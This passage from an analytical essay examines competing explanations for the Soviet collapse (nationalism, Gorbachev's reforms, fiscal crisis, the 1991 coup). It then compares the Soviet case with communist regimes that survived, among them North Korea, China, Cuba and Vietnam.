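The first large protests came in February 1988, when up to a million people in Yerevan, the capital of Armenia, demanded that Karabakh, a mainly Armenian district, be transferred from Azerbaijan to Armenia. That summer, mass movements called popular fronts argued that the Baltic republics of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which Stalin had annexed after his 1939 pact with Hitler, were sovereign nations under imperial rule. Other republics could make the same argument, and the fronts sent them documents and advisers,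 partly on principle and partly because Moscow would find it harder to crush many revolts than one. Beissinger thinks Moscow would easily have repressed the Balts if they had acted alone.

By the summer of 1989, protests on this scale had spread to Georgia, Moldova and western Ukraine. The protests also encouraged East Europeans, whose success that autumn then encouraged Soviet nationalists. Rukh, the Ukrainian national movement, declared on its banners that the peoples of Poland, Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia had rejected communist dictatorship and that it was now the Ukrainians' turn.

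Politicians in Ukraine, the second most populous republic, switched sides late. Leonid Kravchuk, a Party propagandist who had been a bitter enemy of Rukh, took up the cause of Ukrainian sovereignty in 1990 and became the country's first president. In March 1991, 70 per cent of those voting in Ukraine supported a renewed Soviet federation. Only nine months later, voters overwhelmingly chose independence.

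Kuran's idea that people had long hidden their wishes does not explain this shift well, because both votes were secret, so people had no need to disguise their views in March. The March question was vague, and a larger majority endorsed Ukrainian sovereignty on the same day, so the change was smaller than it looks. Even so, many Ukrainians must have changed their minds as the August coup failed and other republics left. This supports Beissinger's view that events did much to create the demand for independence. If so, even someone who knew exactly what Soviet citizens wanted in 1985 could not have foreseen what was coming from that alone.

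Russia's rebellion did the most damage to the union. In June 1990, the Russian republic under Yeltsin declared that its laws took precedence over Soviet law. One Politburo member called a sovereign Russia "the golden daydream of the Balts". Russia had about half of the Soviet population and most of the territory, so the union would have had little left to govern without it.

Russians had the most to lose from the end of the empire, but they were divided. Many intellectuals wanted democracy and allied with the separatists against the Soviet government, striking miners blamed Moscow for shortages, and conservative nationalists could not agree whether to defend the Party. Russians could oppose the Soviet government and still be attached to the country. By December 1991 many supported dissolution, but The Nation's *The Soviet Union, R.I.P.?* reports that large majorities have regretted it since.

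Beissinger's counts of demonstrations do not show how much mass protest influenced decisions in Moscow, so its importance remains in doubt. The rivalry between Yeltsin and Gorbachev was partly an ordinary struggle for power, and the Central Asian republics became independent with little nationalist protest and their communist leaders still in charge. Nationalism explains how the country broke up better than it explains why its leaders first allowed the protests.

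### Comparison with Western living standards

None of these national movements depended on how quickly the American economy was growing. A country's faster growth could undermine a rival government's legitimacy only if the rival's people compared their lives with those in the faster-growing country and blamed their own government for the difference.

Soviet leaders had invited comparison with the United States when the Party's 1961 programme promised to overtake it in output per head by 1970. Because the Party justified its rule with such promises, Soviet citizens had a reason to care about American growth. Kotkin argues that socialism had looked attractive next to the capitalism of the 1930s, with its mass unemployment, but much less so after the West's long postwar boom.

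Privileged people saw the most of the West. Zubok's *Collapse*, in an extract published by The Moscow Times (2022), describes how Brezhnev and his wife watched Soviet news while their grandchildren watched Western films on a Sony television. By 1989 video recorders and personal computers were the most coveted possessions in the Soviet Union, and a trip to the West was the greatest status symbol. Yeltsin visited a supermarket near Houston that September and later wrote that the full shelves made him despair for the Soviet people. He had fallen out with the leadership two years earlier, so the visit could have strengthened his doubts but not started them.

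The evidence that comparison with the West turned the wider public against the regime is much weaker. Most East Germans could watch West German television for decades, but those around Dresden could not. The political scientists Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this difference in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) and found that access to Western television made East Germans more satisfied with their regime. They suggest that it offered an escape from the dullness of communist life. Soviet citizens were also poorer than Westerners throughout the Cold War, including the 1950s, when the regime was secure.

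Comparison with the West therefore probably did most to weaken the Soviet elite's confidence, and it took decades. An American growth lead over China could have the same effect if Chinese officials came to blame one-party rule for the gap. It would have less effect on a ruling party that appeals to nationalism, or to its people's rising incomes, instead of promising to overtake America.

### Disbelief and repression

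Disbelief alone had not endangered the Soviet state. Beissinger finds that cynicism was already widespread under Brezhnev. He also thinks repression could easily have stopped the protesters in 1988 and early 1989. The communist regimes that survived in Asia and Cuba also had failing economies and corrupt officials, and he thinks they lasted mainly because they refused to liberalise politically. The National Interest's *How the Soviet Union Thought Itself to Death* argues that accounts of the collapse neglect glasnost, even as American advocates of pressure hope for a similar collapse in China.

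Kuran's model can accommodate this objection, because fear of punishment helps set each person's threshold. When repression eases, everyone's threshold falls at once, but a cascade follows only if enough people already want change or come to want it. Disbelief and lighter repression were both necessary, and disbelief had existed longer.

Defenders of the legitimacy view can also reply that repression depends on belief, because people are less likely to order or carry out shootings for a cause they have given up. Aron, in *The "Mystery" of the Soviet Collapse*, stresses the role of individuals who acted on ideas, such as Aleksandr Yakovlev, the Politburo member known as the "godfather of glasnost". This reply works well for the later stages, when officials and officers had stopped expecting the state to survive.

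This view explains the start of the reforms less well, because Gorbachev still believed in the system he was trying to repair. He later recalled that in the early years he and his colleagues spoke of improving the system, not of revolution. "Then we believed in such a possibility," he wrote.

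## The view that Gorbachev's choices turned stagnation into collapse

The other members of the Politburo also wanted to improve the system in 1985, but the Oxford political scientist Archie Brown is sure that none of them would have done it Gorbachev's way. In *Gorbachev and Perestroika* (2010), Brown describes a country that was stagnating but faced no economic crisis, much less a political one. The open dissident movement was weaker than it had been ten or twenty years before, and the Party could still reward people who conformed and punish those who did not. Such rewards and punishments have kept far poorer communist governments in power for decades. On this view, the Soviet Union collapsed because Gorbachev made decisions after 1985 that another leader would have avoided.

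Gorbachev's colleagues did not expect a reformer when they chose him, as Heydar Aliyev, then a Politburo member, said in 1990. Gorbachev was already the Party's second secretary, and he called and chaired the meeting on the evening Chernenko died, so he had nearly secured the leadership before anyone voted. Brown examined the transcripts, memoirs and later interviews of the men who had a vote and found only one reformer among them.

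The historian Vladislav Zubok also blames Gorbachev's decisions, but judges them much more harshly. Brown admires Gorbachev for giving up power he could have kept, while Zubok's *Collapse* portrays a well-meaning man who threw away the tools he needed for reform. In *A ship without a captain*, a review of Zubok's book for Engelsberg Ideas, the historian Sergey Radchenko quotes Zubok comparing Gorbachev to a captain who sets off for a promised land with no map and a broken compass.

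### From glasnost to the enterprise law

Glasnost came first, and senior colleagues soon saw the danger. On 15 October 1987 the Politburo discussed a draft speech in which Gorbachev praised "socialist pluralism". Aliyev objected that the idea was alien. Anatoly Lukyanov, a Central Committee secretary, warned that the West would take it to mean sharing power, which the Party would never do. In March 1988 a newspaper printed a long defence of the Stalinist past by Nina Andreeva, a chemistry teacher. Brown recounts in *Mikhail Gorbachev* (2021) that Yegor Ligachev, Gorbachev's deputy in the Party, used Party staff to promote it. *Pravda* took three weeks to publish a reply.

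The alternative was to reform the economy while keeping censorship. According to Times Higher Education's *Russia's redundant revolutionary*, Soviet newspapers discussed this openly, calling it the Chinese model or comparing it with General Pinochet's rule in Chile.

Next, at a Party conference in the summer of 1988, Gorbachev persuaded the delegates to approve contested elections for a new parliament with real powers. His opponents, as Lukyanov had said, wanted to keep the Party's monopoly. In the March 1989 elections, Party members stood against one another on rival programmes, which ended "democratic centralism", the rule that members must obey decisions from above. Brown thinks the elections also turned a revolution from above into a movement from below that neither Gorbachev nor his opponents could control.

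Meanwhile Gorbachev was weakening the Party's staff. In the autumn of 1988 he abolished nearly all of the Central Committee's economic departments, which made up about half of its departments. He had reason to, because many of their officials were obstructing reform, but Party officials also held the command economy together. If a factory's supplies failed to arrive, the regional Party secretary could put pressure on the supplier. Gorbachev removed much of this coordination before there was a market to replace it.

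Conservatives such as Ligachev and Prime Minister Ryzhkov preferred to make planning work better. Zubok suggests that Gorbachev could instead have appointed a "ruling economic junta" with emergency powers to push through market reforms. Zubok has the benefit of hindsight, as did Gorbachev when he later came to think that 1987–88 would have been the right time for much bolder economic reform.

The law on state enterprises, which took effect in January 1988, did more immediate damage. It gave managers more control over production and pay, but the state still fixed most prices and covered most losses, so managers could raise wages without producing more and leave the state to pay. Until then, enterprises had paid one another through accounts at the state bank and could not normally turn that money into banknotes, so little of it was spent on the few goods in the shops. Higher wages turned more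 of it into cash, as did the private cooperatives that a law of May 1988 allowed. Zubok thinks the enterprise law gave people a legal way to loot the state. He calls a related measure, which gave each republic its own accounts, a "camouflaged bomb" under Moscow's power.

A better-tested alternative was the dual-track system that Deng Xiaoping had introduced in China. Producers had to deliver a fixed quota at the state's price but could sell anything above it at market prices. In *Gorbachev vs. Deng*, a review of the historian Chris Miller's *The Struggle to Save the Soviet Economy*, the economist Sergei Guriev discusses why this approach failed in the Soviet Union. Miller shows that Gorbachev and his advisers understood the Chinese reforms well and tried something similar in industry and farming. Guriev adds that a dual-track system works only if the state can enforce the quotas.

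Suppose a steel mill must sell its quota at 100 roubles a tonne, while other buyers will pay 300. It gains 200 roubles on every tonne it diverts. If the fine is 300 roubles a tonne, the mill will obey only if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above two-thirds. A car factory that expects the mill to cheat must buy its steel at 300, so it has to sell cars outside the plan to afford it. Once enough managers think this way, the planned part of the economy fails as well.

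### The fiscal crisis and the interest groups

The Soviet budget was roughly balanced before Gorbachev took office. The table gives the figures Brooks and Wohlforth collected for the years that followed.

| Share of national output (per cent) | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget deficit | 2.4 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11 | 14 | 20 |
| Government's internal debt | 20 | 22 | 36 | 43 | 55 | no figure |

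Miller uses a different series, with a deficit of 10 per cent in 1990 and more than 30 per cent in 1991. Both series show the government losing control, though Miller warns that the numbers are contested. Soviet budget data were so secret that Yuri Andropov, then the Party leader, refused Gorbachev's request to see them in 1982.

Cheaper oil and Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, which reduced tax revenue from vodka, both contributed to the budget deficit, but Guriev takes Miller's account to show that neither was the main cause. The government kept paying more to farms and factories while holding down prices in the shops. If it bought meat at 4 roubles a kilo and sold it at 2, for example, raising the purchase price by 25 per cent, to 5 roubles, would increase the subsidy on each kilo by half, from 2 roubles to 3.

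The government borrowed to cover the gap, and foreign debt rose from 30 per cent of output in 1985 to 80 per cent in 1991 by Miller's figures. As lenders became reluctant, it printed money. By official figures, the state bank issued about 4 billion roubles of new cash in 1986 and about 18 billion in 1989. Most prices could not rise as they would have in a market economy, so people had more roubles than there were goods to buy, and they emptied the shops. By 1989 much of the country was rationing sugar, partly because people used it to distil their own alcohol. Miners who went on strike that July demanded soap. Output was still growing slightly, so falling production cannot explain these first shortages.

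Miller argues that interest groups in the defence industry, agriculture and energy stopped Gorbachev from making the cuts that reform needed. The defence industry alone employed about 15 million people and used 60 per cent of the country's steel. In a conversation that Miller cites, Gorbachev and the head of the planning office, Nikolai Baibakov, agreed that they would lose their jobs if they cut the military budget. Nikita Khrushchev, the last leader to attempt reform on this scale, had lost power in 1964. In Miller's view, Gorbachev therefore had to open up politics to weaken the interest groups, and should have done it faster.

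Guriev finds this convincing on the whole, but notes that Miller's choice of these three groups rests on a single page of another book. He would add the Party apparatus and the KGB, which had more to lose from political reform than from budget cuts, and the leaders of the republics. He also asks why Gorbachev could not buy off his opponents, since if reform made the country richer, there should have been enough to compensate them. He answers that nobody believed Gorbachev would still be able to pay later, so each group held on to what it had.

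On Miller's account, Gorbachev had less freedom than Brown and Zubok suppose, because any leader would have faced the same interest groups. But Gorbachev could have balanced the budget by making consumers pay. He ruled this out because he did not want to use force against the protests that would follow. China's leaders imposed three years of austerity after sending troops against protesters in 1989. A more ruthless Soviet leader could have left the interest groups alone and let living standards fall.

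By 1990 the remaining plans were desperate. The economists Nikolai Petrakov and Grigory Yavlinsky each offered Gorbachev a plan for moving rapidly to a market economy, and Zubok thinks such plans might have saved the country. Beissinger (2023), in *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?*, finds little evidence for this. Any serious plan had to free prices and end subsidies, which would have brought inflation and unemployment. No plan could work until Moscow and the republics settled who was in charge.

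Beissinger also doubts that the fiscal crisis can explain the breakup. In a study of 69 countries, 72 per cent had a domestic debt crisis between 1900 and 2011, and 94 per cent had runaway inflation. These crises led to a coup attempt or mass revolt in fewer than 7 per cent of cases, and to breakups even less often. The Soviet crisis probably mattered most because it left Moscow with nothing to offer the republics just as their leaders were deciding whether to stay.

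### Poland in 1981, Eastern Europe in 1989

Gorbachev told the United Nations in December 1988 that every country had the right to choose its own system. A month later he repeated this to visiting statesmen, including Henry Kissinger. Vadim Medvedev, an ally in the Politburo, warned him that it would cause a crisis in Eastern Europe. Gorbachev replied that the East Europeans would have to decide for themselves how to live.

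The obvious alternative was to send in troops, as Moscow had done in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Brown argues that East Europeans would have thrown out their governments decades earlier if they had not expected the Soviet army to intervene. So Gorbachev's words weakened those governments before any crisis arose, by removing the threat that had kept them in office.

But Moscow had already become reluctant to carry out the threat. Under the Brezhnev Doctrine, it claimed the right to intervene wherever socialism was in danger. Yet when Solidarity challenged Poland's communist government in 1980–81, Brezhnev, Andropov and the Party's chief ideologist, Mikhail Suslov, privately ruled out an invasion. A KGB veteran recalled Andropov saying in 1980 that the quota for interventions abroad was exhausted. The minutes of a Politburo meeting on 10 December 1981 are better evidence than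 a later recollection. They record Andropov saying that the Soviet Union should not send troops even if Solidarity took control of Poland. He worried about Western sanctions and thought Moscow had to put its own country first.

None of these men was a liberal, so the decision is strong evidence that cost alone could restrain Moscow. Wohlforth (2000), in *Ideology and the Cold War*, therefore finds it unsurprising that Gorbachev avoided force in 1989, when money was much tighter. But Moscow had pressed the Polish government to deal with Solidarity itself, and that government imposed martial law three days after the meeting, so Andropov never had to show that he would accept a Poland without communist rule. Gorbachev did accept it, and within months he also accepted the end of communist rule in five other countries.

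Gorbachev was less consistent at home. His government used force against protests in Georgia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan, Tajikistan and Lithuania. Force worked for a time in Azerbaijan, which Beissinger thinks would have headed for independence in 1990 if the army had not occupied Baku that January. It failed in Lithuania, where Marshal Yazov, the defence minister, had thought he could deal with the problem in less than a week. After troops killed fourteen civilians in Vilnius in January 1991, Gorbachev, who had seemed to encourage the operation, denied responsibility. Zubok concludes that it is better not to use force at all than to use it and then back away.

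Beissinger thinks the chance to restore order by force had largely passed by then. Most of the Soviet elite were comfortable bureaucrats from the Brezhnev years who were unwilling to kill on a large scale. With several revolts under way by the summer of 1989, limited violence was no longer enough. Elections in the republics in 1990 gave the protesters parliaments of their own.

### Whether decline dictated the new ideas

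The dispute over Eastern Europe is part of a longer debate about whether Gorbachev's ideas had any independent effect. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that his ideas mostly reflected the country's decline. They reason that if ideas had driven the change, officials who never accepted them should have fought for another policy, yet hard-liners such as Yazov and Akhromeyev agreed that the old course was too expensive.

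Others in the old guard said much the same. Igor Belousov, who ran the commission in charge of the arms industry, told colleagues that "we need START like we need bread and water", referring to the treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. He said he could live with a two-to-one disadvantage. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB and an organiser of the 1991 coup, later admitted that the country had fallen seriously behind in technology. But Oleg Baklanov, the Party secretary for the defence industry, resisted. He claimed that the military took less than 12 per cent of output, against Gorbachev's estimate of 20, though years later he conceded that the figure might have been 15.

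Robert English replied to them in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), arguing that economic decline was necessary for the reforms to begin but not sufficient. In his view, much of the old leadership was corrupt, paid little attention to the outside world, and would have been content to carry on as before. Hard-liners tried to delay arms control and had no consensus for retreat. The reformers' beliefs were sincere, and Gorbachev used economic arguments partly because they worked best on men like Ligachev.

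Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, replied that they had claimed decline made retrenchment the most likely response, not a certain one. A declining power can also lash out or try to hold on, but they thought the odds were heavily against both. They complained, fairly, that English never said how likely he thought the alternatives were, although they put no number on their own view either.

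Brown objects that the United States was much further ahead in the 1950s and 1960s than in 1985, yet the Soviet leaders of that time responded by building more weapons and invading Czechoslovakia. Brooks and Wohlforth can reply that those leaders had a fast-growing economy to draw on. They have more trouble with a point that Brown makes in Rorotoko's *The Human Factor* (2021). Slow growth and backward technology were good reasons to move towards a market economy, but Gorbachev put political reform first, including contested elections, which economic conditions did not require.

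The hard-liners' testimony is also weaker than it looks, because most of it dates from after the collapse and officials in a strict hierarchy may go along with a policy they would never have chosen. Brooks and Wohlforth admit that we cannot know how many of these men wanted to pull back, since others were already making that happen. Some of the pressure on Gorbachev also came from his own economic policies, which had done much to create the deficit and internal debt that were pushing him towards bigger cuts abroad by 1988.

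Both sides can be partly right, since decline may have made some retrenchment likely under almost any leader, while only Gorbachev, among the available leaders, was likely to democratise. Their real disagreement is over Eastern Europe. Brooks and Wohlforth say that Gorbachev would have been quite happy to keep the region if its citizens had not rebelled, but was unwilling to make large sacrifices to hold it. That is probably true, but his own speeches had helped to persuade those citizens that rebellion was safe.

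### The August coup

In the summer of 1991 Gorbachev tried to save the Union by negotiating a new treaty with the republics. On 9 August their leaders met and listed their demands, which the central government could no longer credibly promise to satisfy. Coup plotters detained Gorbachev two days before the treaty was due to be signed.

Many people had foreseen a coup. Shevardnadze publicly warned of dictatorship when he resigned as foreign minister in December 1990, and two months before the coup took place, American intelligence listed a successful coup among four plausible futures for the country. Guriev sees the coup as the revenge of Miller's three interest groups. Baklanov and the head of a farmers' union did join it, but the men who controlled the troops came from the army, the KGB and the interior ministry, which fits Guriev's longer list of interest groups better than Miller's.

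The plotters formally commanded nearly every armed man in the country. They sent tanks into Moscow on 19 August, and tens of thousands of people gathered round the Russian parliament, where Yeltsin had his headquarters. Commanders planned to storm the building on the second night, but several generals and the officers of the KGB's assault unit hesitated, and none of the plotters seems to have given a clear order to attack. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. The next day Yazov withdrew the troops.

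The coup shows that by August 1991 nobody could rely on the army to save the Soviet state, even with hard-liners in charge of it. It is much weaker evidence about earlier years. A Soviet officer had one government to obey in 1988, but in 1991 an elected Russian president was telling him that his orders were illegal. After Vilnius, he could also expect his superiors to blame him for any deaths. Gorbachev's decisions had created both problems, so a leader who had decided differently might still have had an obedient army.

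The republics' leaders had been about to sign a treaty that kept some central government. After the coup failed, they found that they could have far more power than Gorbachev had ever offered.

### If someone else had led

Zubok thinks the more logical course was to continue Andropov's authoritarian rule while introducing radical market reform. Andropov led the Party for only fifteen months before he died in February 1984, aged 69. If he had been healthy, he might have governed for most of the decade.

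Andropov's record gives little reason to expect market reform from him. He tried to get more out of central planning through modest changes, and Wohlforth points out that Gorbachev began with much the same approach and dropped it when it failed. Had he lived, Andropov would probably have done the same by about 1987, with oil prices low and an expensive war in Afghanistan. He could then have tried markets under strict political control. Beissinger doubts that this would have worked as it did in China, where four-fifths of the people lived in the countryside, family farming was a living tradition and foreign investors were looking for cheap labour. But a failed economic reform would not have brought down the Party so long as it kept its censors and its police. Andropov's survival might also have made less difference than one would think, since he had done more than anyone to promote Gorbachev,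 who could still have succeeded him.

The simpler case is a more conservative leader taking over in 1985, possibly Viktor Grishin, the 70-year-old head of the Moscow Party. He would have faced the same fall in the oil price a year later, and oil stayed fairly cheap for most of the 1990s. He would have had to cut imports, squeeze consumers or make the allies pay more. He might have sought an arms treaty and a way out of Afghanistan, since even hard-liners wanted relief. But it is hard to imagine him holding free elections or telling Poles and Hungarians that they could choose their own system.

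The Russian politician Leonid Gozman disagrees. As Window on Eurasia (2021) reports, he thinks that by 1985 the money had run out and the machinery of mass terror had decayed, so another leader could have put off the collapse for several years at most, and only with massive violence. His claim about money does not fit the evidence well, since the deficit in 1985 was about 2 per cent of output and foreign banks were still lending on good terms four years later. The elite's behaviour in 1991 gives his claim about terror better support, but a government with no organised opposition does not need much terror. The political scientist Robert Patman objects more modestly that Gorbachev "uncorked" a demand for change that already existed among a younger and better-educated population. That demand would have grown under Grishin too, though censorship makes it hard for people to find out how many others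 share their views.

One weakness in Brown's case is that Gorbachev's views were much milder in 1985 than in 1988, as Brown himself says, so the other candidates' opinions in 1985 are an uncertain guide to what they would have done later. But Aliyev, Ligachev and Lukyanov lived through the same three years with much the same information and did not change their minds. Under any other member of the 1985 Politburo, therefore, the Party would more likely than not still have governed the Soviet Union in 1995, although the country would have been poorer and would probably have had fewer commitments abroad. No foreign government could have planned on Gorbachev's choices if the men who picked him could not tell what he would do.

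Leadership therefore explains regime collapse best. Gorbachev made the decisions that ended the Party's rule and pushed them through against his colleagues' objections, and no outside pressure required them. *The Soviet Union* (Brown 2017) dates the end of the communist system to 1989–90, when the state still existed. Leadership explains retrenchment less well, because the old guard had begun it in Poland and few of the hard-liners had a serious alternative. Gorbachev did, however, make it faster and far more complete.

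Gorbachev's choices opened the way to the Union's dissolution, which he fought against. He allowed national movements to organise, but other people decided how to use that freedom. Communists and democrats both voted for Russia's declaration of sovereignty, which passed by 907 votes to 13. Brown thinks a democratic Union would certainly have lost the three Baltic republics but might have kept most of the others. After the coup, whether the Union kept those republics depended much more on Yeltsin and Ukrainian voters than on Gorbachev.

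## Whether falling far behind brings a regime down

Every explanation of the Soviet collapse includes decline, if only because it made Gorbachev's colleagues willing to try reform. But a strategist who hopes to repeat the result with China needs a more general claim, that falling far behind tends to bring regimes down. People study the Soviet case because the regime fell, so it cannot establish this claim alone. The strategist would also have to count the regimes that fell far behind and survived.

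### Fifteen communist regimes

*Why Communism Did Not Collapse* (edited by Dimitrov, 2013) counts fifteen communist regimes before 1989. Ten lost power by the end of 1991: the Soviet Union, Mongolia and eight in Eastern Europe. The other five, in China, Vietnam, Laos, North Korea and Cuba, stayed in power.

All fifteen regimes lagged behind the West, so the lag by itself cannot explain why some fell and others survived. The size of the lag does not explain it either. In 1989, output per head (in 1990 dollars) averaged $5,915 in Eastern Europe, where the regimes fell, against $1,827 in China and $922 in Laos, where they survived. If anything, poorer regimes were more likely to survive, although Albania and Mongolia were also poor and both regimes fell.

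The timing also fits poorly with the idea that falling behind brings a regime down. From 1976 to 1988 all fifteen regimes were in power and behind the West, and none collapsed in those 195 regime-years. Then ten collapsed within three years. Something besides the gap must have changed, and the obvious candidate is Soviet policy. Once Moscow stopped protecting its allies, each successful protest encouraged the next. The ten collapses are therefore closer to one large event than to ten independent tests of the effect of falling behind.

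China was poor in 1989, but its economy had been growing quickly for a decade, so it was not falling further behind. North Korea and Cuba are better tests of decline, because their economies shrank after they lost Soviet aid.

### North Korea

By most accounts, the two Koreas had similar incomes until about 1970. The Korea Times (2026) reports estimates from the South's central bank that put North Korea's total income in 2025 at 1.8 per cent of South Korea's. Income per head was about 3.6 per cent of the South's. By comparison, the CIA estimated that the Soviet economy was over half the size of the American one.

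The Korean gap has also grown faster than the Soviet one did. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*, Southern income per head was 22 times the Northern level in 2016 and about 29 times in 2024. That ratio grew by about 3.5 per cent a year, whereas America's lead over the Soviet Union grew by about 1 per cent a year in the decade before Gorbachev. North Korea publishes few statistics, so these figures are rough, but no plausible error would make the gap as small as the Soviet one.

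The North Korean regime's worst years came in the 1990s. Russian aid stopped, the economy spiralled downwards, and in 1994 the country's founder, Kim Il Sung, died and left power to his less charismatic son, Kim Jong Il. Byman and Lind (2010), in *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy*, estimate that the famine of 1996–97 killed upwards of a million people. In 1997 the commander of American forces in Korea said that the country would "disintegrate", and a team of American government and outside experts predicted collapse within five years. In 1994 some American officials had reportedly agreed to support giving North Korea nuclear reactors because they thought the regime would be gone before Washington had to deliver them.

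Byman and Lind explain the North Korean regime's survival partly by who went hungry. The state sorts families into "core", "wavering" and "hostile" classes, largely according to what their relatives did under Japanese rule and during the Korean War. It rewards core families with homes in Pyongyang, where rations during the famine were sometimes double those in the provinces. Starvation was probably worst in about 35 rural counties that the government closed to the World Food Program. These counties may have held internal exiles and prison camps.

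Kim could afford this because he needed the support of very few people. Estimates of the elite that kept him in power range from 200 to 5,000. Spending $100,000 a year on each of 5,000 people would have cost $500 million, or 2.5 per cent of an economy that Byman and Lind put at about $20 billion. If the economy had then halved, the same spending would have taken only 5 per cent of it. A ruler in this position can let the country become much poorer without losing the people who could remove him. Kim also kept the army content by spending perhaps a quarter of output on the military, a larger share than in most estimates for the Soviet Union.

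Everyone else lived under close surveillance. An official watched each neighbourhood group of thirty to fifty families, and the regime punished offenders' relatives as well as the offenders. In Kuran's terms, hardly anyone had a threshold low enough to start a protest, however unhappy people were.

Foreign governments also helped North Korea, because they feared that its collapse would bring refugees, loose nuclear weapons and perhaps a war. From the late 1990s, South Korea, the United States, China and Japan gave it more than $6 billion in aid. So even a rival's enemies may prefer that it not collapse.

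The gap with the South also gave North Korea's leaders a reason to avoid reform. In Dimitrov's collection, the historian Charles Armstrong argues that they had seen West Germany absorb East Germany and feared that opening up would let South Korea do the same to them. Gorbachev responded to decline by opening the Soviet Union, but the Kims mostly kept their country closed even though they faced a much larger gap.

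North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, about a decade after the famine. Byman and Lind think the bomb served both to deter stronger enemies and to keep the army loyal, since it gave hungry soldiers with Second World War tanks a weapon that the South did not have. The regime had already survived its worst crisis without a tested weapon, so a nuclear deterrent does not explain how it kept power at home. But after more than three decades of falling behind the South, North Korea was much more dangerous to attack than before.

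None of this made the regime's survival certain. Kim Jong Il reportedly faced an attempted coup and several assassination attempts, according to *Why North Korea Survives*, by the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens in Persuasion. But North Korea's survival is hard to reconcile with any simple rule that a regime falls once it is far enough behind.

### China in 1989

China came closer to collapse than North Korea did, even though China's economy was much healthier. In his comparison of the Chinese and Soviet reforms in Dimitrov's collection, the political scientist Thomas Bernstein describes how an attempt to free prices in 1988 set off panic buying. People were angry about inflation and corruption. When Hu Yaobang, a reformist former Party leader, died in April 1989, students gathered to mourn him, and the protests spread to an estimated 170 cities. Workers joined in and set up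 independent trade unions.

The leadership split. Zhao Ziyang, the Party's general secretary, wanted to talk to the students, while Deng Xiaoping, who held the real power, saw the protests as the start of a counter-revolution. Declaring martial law failed to clear the streets, and on the night of 3 June the army cleared them by force, killing hundreds or possibly thousands of people. Zhao spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

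The Chinese Communist Party's willingness to shoot protesters does not fully explain its survival. The rulers of Romania and Albania followed events in Beijing closely and used force against their own demonstrators, which hastened their fall. Dimitrov thinks they badly overestimated their popularity and the loyalty of their security forces. China's leaders, by contrast, had firm control of the army, and a decade of farm reform had quickly raised living standards for a largely rural population. Most peasants either ignored the protests or approved of the crackdown.

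Economic performance did matter, but the important thing seems to have been whether most people's lives were getting better, not how far they lagged behind American lives. This weakens the case for a strategy of outgrowing China, because faster American growth does not stop Chinese incomes from rising.

The Chinese case is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the regime's survival was not inevitable. Dimitrov accepts that it could have broken down in 1989. If Deng had sided with Zhao and the Party had then lost control, historians might now cite China's poverty as the cause.

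### Cuba and Vietnam

Cuba lost its Soviet subsidies and went through years of shrinking output. The United States tightened its embargo with laws in 1992 and 1996. The Cuban Communist Party made only narrow concessions. It allowed markets in tourism, some export industries and small family businesses, and began to admit religious believers as members. It did not begin a broader programme of economic reform until 2011.

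In Dimitrov's view, American hostility helped Fidel Castro's government by making its warnings of a foreign threat believable. Soviet leaders had lost that advantage by the late 1980s, when Gorbachev's friendly summits with Reagan made it hard to present the West as an enemy. If this is right, an open American campaign to bring down a rival regime could help keep it in power.

Vietnam, by contrast, broke up collective farms and legalised private business from 1986, and its economy grew by an average of 6.9 per cent a year until 2011. The Communist Party kept its monopoly of power throughout. A communist party whose country has fallen behind can evidently respond by giving up the command economy and still stay in power.

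Moscow might have found this harder, because the more backward economies had the advantage of less central allocation. China's planners, whose approach was similar to that of Vietnam's reformers, never allocated more than about 800 products centrally, while Soviet planners allocated close to 50,000. Dimitrov therefore doubts that the Soviet Union could have let markets gradually outgrow the plan.

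### Revolutionary origins and the capacity to adapt

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way trace the durability of revolutionary regimes to how they began. With two colleagues, they studied every authoritarian regime between 1900 and 2015 and found that those born in violent social revolution lasted unusually long, even with poor economies and disastrous policies (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020, *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*). These regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average, against 15 for other authoritarian regimes, according to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II*.

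*The Durability of Revolutionary Regimes*, an earlier article by Levitsky and Way, defines a revolutionary regime as one that comes to power through a sustained, violent and ideological struggle from below and then tries to remake society. Such a regime soon faces serious military threats. To survive them, the ruling party unites and builds a large, loyal army and police force. It also destroys independent centres of power, such as churches and landowners. Decades later, discontented people have no organisation to join, and the officers who might stage a coup have spent their careers inside the party's system.

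The theory explains how the Soviet regime could lag behind the West for so long. *Revolution and Dictatorship*, by Levitsky and Way, includes a chapter on Soviet durability. It is less obvious why such a regime should then fall in a few years. The effect may fade as the founders die. In 1989 veterans of the revolution still ran China and Cuba, and Kim Il Sung still ruled North Korea. The Soviet founders were long dead, and Yugoslavia and Albania had lost theirs in the 1980s. But patterns like this are easy to find among so few countries.

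Dimitrov disagrees that origins made a difference in 1989. The table sorts his fifteen regimes by how he says they took power.

| How the regime took power | Fell in 1989–91 | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Revolution | 4 (Soviet Union, Mongolia, Albania, Yugoslavia) | 4 (China, Vietnam, North Korea, Cuba) |
| Elections or foreign imposition | 6 (Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland, Romania) | 1 (Laos) |

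Four of the eight revolutionary regimes survived, compared with one of the seven others. Dimitrov points out that some revolutionary regimes fell, but this is a weak objection, because an advantage can improve the odds of survival without guaranteeing it. Fifteen cases are still too few to settle the matter. If origins made no difference, at least four of the five survivors would be revolutionary regimes by chance about 18 per cent of the time. It is also doubtful that North Korea belongs in the revolutionary group, because the Soviet army had put Kim Il Sung in power. The longer record that Levitsky and Way use is better evidence for their view.

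Dimitrov argues that communist regimes last as long as they keep adapting. They can adapt by reforming the economy, finding a new ideology (usually nationalism), bringing potential rivals into the party, and giving citizens ways to hold officials to account. Once they stop adapting, he argues, political reform becomes dangerous. Elections with some choice of candidate strengthened the Party in Vietnam but undermined it in the Soviet Union.

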